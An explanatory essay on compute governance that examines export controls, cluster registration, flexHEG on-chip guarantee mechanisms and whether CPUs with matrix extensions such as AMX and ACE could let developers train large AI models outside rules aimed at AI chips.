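# Restricting AI Training to Specialised Hardware, and Whether CPUs Offer a Way Round

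## Hardware checks on AI training and the assumption behind them

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that works through computing hardware. Its advocates want governments to use control over chips to find out who is training large AI models and, in some cases, to stop them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for focusing on chips. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer with advanced chips, and the arithmetic operations that chips perform can be counted. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can be copied freely.

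High-end data-centre AI chips are also a tiny share of all chips produced, less than 0.00025 per cent as of 2023 according to an estimate cited by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A rule covering only those chips would leave almost all other chip users unaffected. That advantage lasts only as long as developers cannot do the same training on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every server and personal computer, and most hardware proposals take for granted that they cannot.

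### What training computes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each consisting mostly of a table of numbers called weights or parameters. To process text, the computer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies that list by a layer's table, an operation called matrix multiplication, in which every output is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, so processing one token in that layer takes about 16.8 million multiplications and about as many additions.

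Training adds a correction step. The computer compares the network's predicted next token with the real one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The backward step is mostly matrix multiplication too.

Counting the operations gives a rule of thumb for the size of a training run. Going forward, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Going backward takes about four, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on each layer's inputs. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, the total is

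training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve only part of that peak, and engineers call this share utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 would train the small model in about three and a half days.

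A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which European law imposes extra duties, would take the same chip about 800 years. Ten thousand of these chips would finish it in a month. Developers of the largest models therefore build clusters, which regulators may be able to find.

### Types of processor

The multiplications inside a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip with more arithmetic units finishes them sooner, provided its memory can supply data fast enough. Space on a chip is limited, and the main types of chip differ in how they use it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists them from least to most specialised: CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs.

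A CPU uses much of its silicon to run one unpredictable sequence of instructions quickly. Large stores of fast memory keep recent data close by, and other circuits predict which instruction will come next. This design suits operating systems, databases and web browsers, but leaves less room for arithmetic circuits.

Unlike CPUs, graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images, sacrifice speed on any single sequence of instructions for thousands of simple units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Data-centre GPUs also have blocks that only multiply matrices, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor, to supply those blocks with data.

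A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of logic blocks whose wiring the owner can change after buying it. It can imitate a custom circuit for nearly any task, but the changeable wiring takes up space and slows the chip down. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its task fixed at the factory. Google's TPU is an ASIC that does neural-network arithmetic very efficiently but can't do the ordinary work of a server.

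The term "AI chip" covers any processor that its maker designed, or mainly sells, for neural-network arithmetic, such as a data-centre GPU or a TPU. The boundary between AI chips and CPUs is not sharp, since CPU makers have started to put small matrix-multiplying circuits, called matrix extensions, into their cores. A CPU can also carry out every operation that training requires, but it is slower, uses more electricity and costs more for the same work.

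### Sale, registration and on-chip checks

Governments can check AI hardware by controlling who buys it, requiring owners of large clusters to register them, or having functions built into the chips. Controls on sale and export have been law the longest. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the US Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later, and then extended them to chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rules sort chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

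Chinese companies could still use chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a third country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office inside the Commerce Department, issued a rule to stop anyone getting round the controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China, Macau or another listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so dividing a cluster between sites does not avoid the requirement. The requirement can also arise after the sale, if a data centre starts renting its chips to such a company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets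 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A licence requirement still allows approved sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. It also reports that Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip the US government allowed it to sell to China.

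Many in Congress want less discretion over chip exports. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would require a licence to export chips above a set level of power and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher level, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By early December three chip bills were close to passage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century but had not yet passed in 2026. The Match Act covers the machines that make chips, and the Chip Security Act covers chips after they have left the country. The AI Overwatch Act, in Eastland's account, would stop sales to China of chips on a par with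 Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the revised text as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. A separate bill, which would reward people who report smuggling with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, has passed the Senate and awaits the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

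Registration of clusters is less established. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reporting of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Roughly 100,000 H100s running at 16 bits would reach that computing threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still counts it as evidence that such reporting is administratively possible, but concedes that nobody tested how accurate it would be if a company wanted to hide something. The November export rule has some elements of a register. Exporters must file monthly reports on certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, giving the buyer, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports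 and power use.

On-chip mechanisms are the most ambitious of the checks, and smuggling is the main argument for them. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then shipped them to China. A chip that could report its location would make this harder. In the simplest design, the chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay puts an upper limit on its distance from that server. CNAS also describes two stronger designs. One caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer can run small jobs but cannot assemble a cluster for training a frontier model. The other, offline licensing, lets a chip work only while it holds a valid licence. The chip's operations use up the licence, after which it slows down or stops. O'Gara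 and colleagues also describe chips that would produce trustworthy reports about a training run, such as how much compute it used. How well a chip could recognise the kind of network being trained is a harder question.

Most of these hardware checks do not exist in a form that a government could rely on. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed on-chip counting of operations among those that still need research. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and an owner could easily falsify their readings. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

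The Chip Security Act would require much less. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the committee text of March 2026, which counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". If the Commerce Department chose audits, an exporter could comply without changing the chip. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) also reports that the bill, which the committee passed 42–0, does not force companies to fit location tracking or remote shut-off. The version Eastland describes in December calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring.

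Even the tracking requirement is disputed. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia has since announced that overseas firms renting out its chips must adopt software that can track where the processors are. It is now hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible, but there is still little evidence here about the feasibility of licensing or bandwidth caps, which remain proposals.

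### Amount of training and kind of model

Some rules on training are based on the amount of computation used. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator can estimate the amount without inspecting the computation itself, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time. There is less agreement on what to include in the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that most estimates count only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The figures also come from the developers, and Ansari finds no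 independent technical means of verifying them in the EU, the US or the UK.

Other rules depend on the kind of model. They might ban training a particular type of network, for example, or exempt a harmless use. The November export rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Counting operations doesn't help apply this exemption, because the same 10²⁴ FLOP could go into a recommender or a chatbot, so the rule relies on a filing with BIS instead.

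The European threshold counts FLOP on any processor, so a developer who passed 10²⁵ FLOP on CPUs would have the same duties as one who used GPUs. Moving to CPUs would let that developer avoid only the hardware checks that might help enforce the threshold, such as an export licence or on-chip counter through which someone else might have noticed the run.

### The argument in four premises

The case for acting only on AI chips rests on four premises.

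1. A rule can tell the chips it covers from the chips it leaves alone.
2. Training a large model on the uncovered chips costs far more.
3. That extra cost deters the people whom the rule is supposed to stop.
4. The cost gap lasts for as long as the rule has to work.

If all four hold, whoever controls AI chips comes close to controlling large-scale training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states the underlying assumption cautiously, saying that training a cutting-edge model "usually relies on specialized hardware". This describes what developers do while they can buy AI chips, and leaves open whether the chips are necessary or merely convenient. Doubts that they are necessary gained some support in 2019, when researchers reported that their program SLIDE had trained one type of network faster on a CPU than on a GPU.

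Each premise can fail on its own. If the rules don't distinguish well between AI chips and other chips, a company can sell an AI chip under another name, whatever CPUs cost. The second premise concerns the penalty factor k, which is the cost of a training run on CPUs divided by the cost of the same run on AI chips. If a run costs $100 million on AI chips, it costs $300 million on CPUs when k is 3 and $10 billion when k is 100. A rich company or a government might well pay $300 million to escape a ban. The third premise therefore depends as much on what the buyer would pay as on the chip, and also on whether anyone would notice that many CPUs in one place.

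The fourth must hold for a minimum period. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so CPUs would have to stay uncompetitive for at least that long for the mechanisms to be worth building. A constant k would not be enough by itself. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have been adding the equivalent of a doubled training budget about every nine months. While that continues, it also gets cheaper to reach any given level of ability on CPUs, even if AI chips keep the same lead.

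## Whether a chip can forbid a kind of neural network

The strictest rule a government could build into a chip would limit the size of the networks trained on it and allow only permitted architectures. A network's architecture is its arrangement of layers and the way numbers pass between them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, whose layers let each token draw on information from the tokens before it. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, slide a small table of weights across a picture. Recurrent networks process a text in order and carry a running summary from one token to the next. A government that thought one of these families dangerous might want to stop people training it while still allowing the others.

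The closest proposal to such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, had the original idea. An early outline, *Memo* (2024), mentions rules that would limit the "type and size of computations" a chip may run. ARIA later commissioned a three-part study of how this might work.

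### The flexHEG design

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small second processor. This processor, now called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Ideally, it would have access to the instructions going to the chip, the data going in and out, snapshots of the chip's memory, and usage figures such as the number of operations. If the chip's maker keeps the design secret, the guarantee processor may be unable to rely on the chip's reports about itself, and would then have to use the traffic passing through it and its own clock.

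The guarantee processor could check a job before it starts. The developer would submit a compute graph, which lists the job's operations and the data each one uses, and the processor would compare it with its rules. While the job ran, the processor would check that the chip was doing what the developer had declared. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests recomputing a random sample of the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a guarantee processor with roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power could recheck one unit's work.

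If a job breaks a rule, the guarantee processor withholds permission and the chip does not carry out the instruction. The guarantee processor could also cut off the chip's communications or reduce its power supply. None of this damages the chip, which can then run a permitted job.

Tampering has harsher consequences. Battery-powered sensors detect breaks in the enclosure, for example by measuring the resistance of a wire mesh in its walls. If they detect one, the system erases the secret keys it uses to sign its reports, and it may also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per chip.

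The rules would be software so that governments could change them later. An update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as several governments. A chip would stop working if it missed an update, which might be due every three months.

The rules on size are fairly concrete. They include caps on total training FLOP, the amount of training data and the number of chips in a cluster, and licences for runs in a certain size range. The rules on type are vaguer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that chips could block "particularly risky types of models" above some low compute limit if research shows that some architectures are riskier than others, but they do not name a risky architecture. They think a chip might establish whether a developer had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but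 that this may not be very useful to know at present.

### What a chip can measure

Hardware can measure operations, clock cycles, memory traffic and power draw, and a guarantee processor can also record which other chips its own chip exchanges data with. Petrie and Aarne show how to combine the operation counts for a run spread over many chips. Each guarantee processor keeps a table of the highest operation count it has for each chip. It sends this table along with any data, and the recipient keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip.

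Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps a table with a separate row for every chip, A gets the correct total of 3,000. If each kept only a single total, A would count its own 2,000 operations twice and get 5,000. A table for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips already exchange.

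A developer could still defeat the count by splitting one long run into several and presenting the half-trained network as new data each time. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a waiting period before it can be used. They calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take at least 30 months. A cap on size therefore looks feasible in principle, provided the enclosures remain secure.

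An architecture is harder to recognise because a running total can't capture it. A chip in a large cluster handles only part of the network, and its share of the work may look like ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the network is. To identify the architecture, the guarantee processors would have to piece together what all the chips did and in what order.

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a block of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip runs about ten kernels a second and that describing each one takes about a kilobyte. At that rate, the combined record for 100,000 chips grows by a gigabyte every second, and the record for a million chips grows faster than a solid-state drive can store it. Ten kernels a second is probably an underestimate, since one training step on a large network can involve thousands. The guarantee processors would have to divide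 the analysis among themselves, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that for a rule about architecture.

Programmers can also write the same network in several ways. For example, they routinely turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication because chips do matrix multiplication quickly. A rule that blocked only the usual sequence of operations would miss the rewritten version, so the rule would have to depend on what the program computes.

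Rice's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, seems to be an obstacle here. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless every program's function has that property or none does. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI chips. It probably matters less than it seems to, because the theorem is about arbitrary programs, including ones that never finish. A regulator could require programs to take a restricted form, or could examine a record of the operations the chip actually performed.

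Restricting the form of the program would come closest to making a chip that runs only permitted architectures. Developers could use the hardware only through an approved software framework, which would offer a limited set of operations and require them to declare the number of layers and parameters. The framework could also require the whole computation to be planned in advance, with no steps that depend on the data. That rule would exclude sparse mixture-of-experts models, whether or not anyone considered them risky, because the data determines which few of their many sub-networks process each token. Many of the largest current models are of this kind.

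A government could avoid most of the analysis by approving programs one at a time. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities might sign particular jobs as safe, such as running a known model with known safeguards, so the chip would only have to check the signature. This could work well for finished models, but it suits research badly because researchers change their training programs constantly and each change would need a new signature. If the authority instead signed a general library for matrix multiplication, the chip would run any network that a developer built with that library.

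### What a chip has to infer

Other facts about a job have to be worked out from these measurements, such as whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Training changes the weights, and chips that train a model together regularly exchange their calculated corrections. A guarantee processor that could read the chip's memory should detect this. An outsider who sees only electricity use and network traffic has less evidence. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a company that claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference when it is using the whole building for one training run.

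Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten architectures, using power consumption, network bandwidth, and how busy the chips' cores and memory were. The classifiers were trained on records such as those of the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. They only had to tell AI training from other work, which is easier than telling a forbidden architecture from a permitted one. The figure also comes from cooperative settings, and Ansari finds no systematic test of how the classifiers perform when people disguise their work. Ansari also notes that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several cloud providers.

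Even 95 per cent accuracy would be too low for a chip that blocks jobs automatically. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and that the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both forbidden and legitimate jobs. The chip would block 95 of the forbidden runs but also 495 of the 9,900 legitimate jobs, so about five out of six blocked jobs would be legitimate.

A human inspector could correct some of these mistakes, but Petrie and Aarne note that an innocent developer may not want to reveal what the job was. They also worry about the opposite error, in which a developer who does not mind being caught keeps modifying a forbidden job until the chip accepts it, although the modified version might run less efficiently. They say that researchers still need to assemble examples of compliant and non-compliant jobs before anyone can build and test a proper classifier.

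It is often impossible to infer the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues note that when a model searches a program for security holes, the chip cannot detect whether its owner wants to repair them or exploit them. Nor can a chip easily detect whether it is training a complete system or one of several parts that a developer will combine later, for which they give mixture-of-experts systems as an example. This concern applies mainly to parts trained separately, because the sub-networks in most current mixture-of-experts models train together and the chips exchange a lot of data, which a guarantee processor would detect.

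Petrie and colleagues think it unlikely that a chip could check compliance fully automatically, at least in early versions. They expect that developers will have to share some information with the authorities and allow occasional inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists architecture verification among the possible uses of flexHEGs, but describes the modules as "conceptual". Petrie and Aarne do mention a prototype that measures power use. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI, starting from when a manufacturer begins work on them.

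### Why the rule binds only chips that carry the check

Even if engineers solved all these problems, a developer could run a forbidden network on a chip without a guarantee processor. A programmable processor carries out whatever instructions it is given. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any computation that any other such machine could, given enough time and memory. Modern processors are universal in the same sense, apart from their limited memory. Even a twenty-year-old laptop could run any architecture, though training a large transformer on it would take impractically long. A ban on an architecture therefore wouldn't prevent developers from training it on unchecked CPUs, but would make the training slower and more expensive.

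Petrie and colleagues accept that their rules would have this gap. In 2024 they wrote that the mechanisms belonged in powerful data-centre chips, not in personal devices. In 2025 they wrote that determined people would always be able to get some computing power without the checks. To keep the gap small, they would monitor the factories that make AI chips and register powerful AI chips, which is much easier than doing the same for CPUs.

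The alternative is to put the check into CPUs as well. A second processor could be added, since many Intel CPUs already contain one, the Management Engine, which handles functions such as theft protection. But it would have to check a wide variety of software. An AI chip receives large, repetitive jobs, while a CPU core carries out billions of instructions a second for browsers, databases, games and payroll systems, and programmers write new software for it every day. Much of this software multiplies matrices, including programs for 3D graphics, weather forecasting and sound processing. The guarantee processor would have to examine all of it to find forbidden networks, and a check that wrongly stopped one ordinary program in twenty would make a computer unusable.

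Other parts of the flexHEG design would also cause problems in CPUs. Computers in hospitals and banks would stop working if they missed a compulsory update, and some authority could decide which programs the world's computers may run. CPUs already in use would still lack the check.

Exempting small users would make the scheme less intrusive. Petrie and colleagues would exempt small clusters of AI chips from other rules, as long as each cluster could exchange data with the outside only slowly. Personal computers might qualify for a similar exemption. Servers are harder to exempt because ordinary websites and databases depend on fast connections between many CPUs. A regulator would then be looking for suspiciously large groups of CPUs, which is more like registering clusters than forbidding an architecture.

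### Chips that run only one family of models

A chipmaker can also restrict a chip by leaving out the circuits that other networks need. Such a chip cannot run those networks, so it has no rules to update and never misclassifies a network.

In June 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Etched said that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks, and that in return a server with eight of the chips would do the work of 160 H100s. That comparison is the company's own, but a customer might accept a restricted chip for such a gain in speed, without any law requiring it.

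Sohu's restriction to transformers does not suit regulators' purposes, because the most capable language models, which governments worry about most, are transformers. The restriction also does not distinguish a small transformer from a very large one. In addition, Etched designed Sohu to run finished models, whereas the rules in question are about training.

Making a chip that runs everything except transformers would be much harder, because transformers and other networks use the same circuits to multiply matrices. Even a specialised chip may run many kinds of network. Google's first TPU, which the company began using in its data centres in 2015, could only run trained models and mostly multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, yet Google used it for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. To exclude transformers, a designer would have to remove circuits or memory that permitted networks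 probably need too.

A government could still exempt some fixed-function chips from its restrictions. It might let anyone buy a chip that can run only one harmless model, because the buyer could not reprogram it to train other models. This would help only if the government also controlled programmable chips. The exempt chip would also become obsolete when its model did.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

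Nvidia has already tried selling programmable chips that slow down for one unwanted use. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. Miners repeat a set calculation as fast as possible in the hope of earning coins, and Ethereum was the most profitable coin to mine on these cards. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. In May, it extended the limit to new versions of several other cards.

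Nvidia said that the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) enforced the limit together. In March, weeks after the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit on the RTX 3060. By August outside programmers had recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed on limited cards, and in May 2022, a little over a year after the launch, a mining company released software that recovered all of it.

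Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter lost its purpose. The following month, users reported that Nvidia's latest driver no longer applied it.

Recognising Ethereum mining was easier than recognising a neural architecture would be. Every miner had to perform the same prescribed calculation, since the Ethereum network would have rejected anything else, whereas a developer can change a neural network in many ways and still get a useful model. But the gaming cards had no sealed enclosures, and Nvidia could not inspect buyers' machines. The limiter's failure is therefore good evidence against a check in drivers and firmware on hardware in private hands, but weaker evidence against a sealed flexHEG chip in a data centre that inspectors visit.

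Miners could also avoid the limiter by buying an older Nvidia card or an AMD card. Nvidia did not slow down cards it had already sold, and AMD said in March 2021 that it would not block mining or any other use of its cards. These alternatives were gaming cards with similar performance, whereas a developer who switches from AI chips to CPUs gives up a great deal of speed.

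## Where a CPU ends and an AI chip begins

The first premise, that a rule can separate AI chips from other chips, used to be easy to defend because CPUs were very slow at neural-network arithmetic. Some CPU cores now have matrix extensions that can multiply more than a thousand pairs of numbers at once, and the largest server CPUs have begun to exceed the limits that US export rules set for AI chips.

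### How a matrix extension works

An ordinary multiply instruction in a CPU multiplies two numbers. Vector instructions, which CPU makers added in the 1990s, apply one operation to a row of numbers. Intel's AVX-512 instructions, for example, work on 512-bit registers (tiny stores inside the core). Each register holds 64 numbers of 8 bits each, so one instruction can multiply 64 pairs.

A matrix instruction gets more multiplications out of the same inputs by using each number several times. Given two lists of three numbers, a vector instruction multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, which makes three products. A matrix instruction multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which makes nine. The advantage grows with the length of the lists.

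XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) explains how matrix multiplication works in AI Compute Extensions (ACE), a new standard for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. The matrix instruction takes two 512-bit registers, each holding 16 groups of four 8-bit numbers. It matches every group in one register with every group in the other, multiplies the four pairs of numbers in each match, and adds up the products. This produces 256 results from 1,024 multiplications, and the vector instruction performs only a sixteenth as many multiplications. The core stores the results in a block of registers called a tile. By repeating the instruction with new inputs and adding the results to the tile, a program can build up the large matrix products that neural networks need.

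Intel was the first to put such circuits into x86 server chips, adding Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) in 2023 to Xeon, its line of CPUs for servers and workstations. An AMX unit can perform 2,048 operations per clock cycle on 8-bit numbers or 1,024 on 16-bit numbers, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. XPU.pub puts the unit's size at 12 per cent of the processor's area, including the nearest caches. Intel advertises AMX for training models as well as running them.

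Arm, which licenses CPU designs and instruction sets to other companies, has a counterpart called the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). Apple's M4 chips for tablets and laptops have it, as does the LX2, a Chinese server CPU. In some Arm and IBM designs, several cores share one matrix unit. XPU.pub prefers this arrangement because few programs need the unit at the same moment, and those that use it benefit from a powerful one.

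ACE will bring matrix instructions to many more CPUs. According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, Intel has put AMX only into Xeon chips, while Intel and AMD intend ACE for everything from servers to notebooks. AMD's Zen 7 generation will apparently have it first, and Intel's timing is unclear. In July 2026 an AMD engineer, Gopalasubramanian (2026), in *[X86] Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support*, posted code to add ACE support to LLVM, a widely used toolkit for translating programs into machine instructions.

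ACE will probably not turn these CPUs into rivals for AI chips. The standard specifies what the instruction computes but not how many multipliers a core must have, so a chipmaker can calculate the results one row at a time with roughly the multipliers a core already has. XPU.pub expects this design to add only about 3 per cent to the core's area. A full set of multipliers would fill the tile faster, but the program would still have to move the results out one row at a time. XPU.pub therefore expects AI models to speed up only modestly. TechSpot reports that the standard is for smaller models and tasks that need a quick response, and is not meant to replace GPUs in large-scale training.

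### How US export rules classify a chip

The main entry for AI chips on the US export control list, numbered 3A090, covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". That describes any CPU. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its total processing performance (TPP), its performance density and its intended market.

The formula for the first of these is

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length,

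summed over all the processing units on the chip. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, hence the 2. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has a logic area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. Without this measure, a company could avoid the rule by dividing one large AI chip into several small ones, each with a low TPP.

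The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which restated the whole entry that February. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets both conditions in any one row.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
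| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Data-centre chips in the upper tier need a full licence. Those in the lower tier qualify for a faster procedure, in which the exporter notifies BIS and waits for its answer. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, and qualify for the faster procedure if it is higher.

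The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these two tiers in October 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to export chips to China, provided the chips have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The revision did not change the thresholds for the two tiers.

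A note to entry 3A090 lists the kinds of chip it covers, including GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, FPGAs and ASICs, but doesn't mention CPUs. Another entry does name CPUs, and it has a much lower threshold, which Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* gives as 8 trillion operations per second. BIS may therefore have meant to leave CPUs out of 3A090, but the entry's thresholds don't exempt a CPU that is fast enough.

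Chip factories face a stricter test, because a factory making another company's design may not know how fast the chips will run. It must presume that any chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer belongs to the upper tier. An approved or authorised designer can rebut this by vouching for the chip's performance. Otherwise, the presumption can be rebutted only if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, though the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The presumption also covers CPUs, and large server CPUs have far more than 30 billion transistors, so a factory must treat one from an unapproved Chinese designer as an AI chip.

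### CSET's search for controlled CPUs

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products in about 2024 to see which ones the rule covered. It included CPUs that can accelerate AI work. Makers of CPUs rarely publish the number of operations per second that the formula needs, so for most of them CSET calculated it as

operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed,

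and then multiplied by the bit length.

For example, Intel's Xeon 8592+, a server CPU from late 2023, has 64 cores, which run at 2.9 billion cycles per second (2.9 GHz) when all are busy. With AMX, it can perform 2,048 × 64 × 2.9 billion, or about 380 trillion, 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 3,040. Its two dies (pieces of silicon) measure about 1,530 square millimetres together, which gives a density of 2.0 and puts it in the lower tier.

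CSET found 13 Xeons that appeared to qualify for the faster procedure. It also found four chips, which it classed as CPUs, that might need a full licence: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy, and Tesla's D1. The evidence that CPUs have reached this upper tier is weaker. Tachyum is a start-up that had not delivered a Prodigy by late 2025, so the Prodigy figures are its own claims about an unfinished product. Tesla designed the D1 to train neural networks for its cars, so it is an AI chip in the sense used here, even though its cores can run general programs.

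The Xeons are ordinary commercial products, but their classification depends on which clock speed an exporter uses. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel advertised one. At its guaranteed base speed of 1.9 GHz, the Xeon 8592+ has a TPP of about 1,990 and a density of 1.3, and needs no licence under 3A090. The rule's phrase "theoretical peak" suggests using the higher speed, but CSET noted that BIS had not said which speed to use for a CPU.

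Intel could also keep these chips outside the rule by disabling AMX. The Xeon 8592+ would then rely on its vector instructions, which perform up to 256 8-bit operations per core per cycle, and its TPP would fall to about 380. CSET expected American firms to make such versions for China quickly. It noted that Intel had already disabled vector instructions on its Alder Lake CPUs, first by changing the chip's internal code and later by physically fusing them off.

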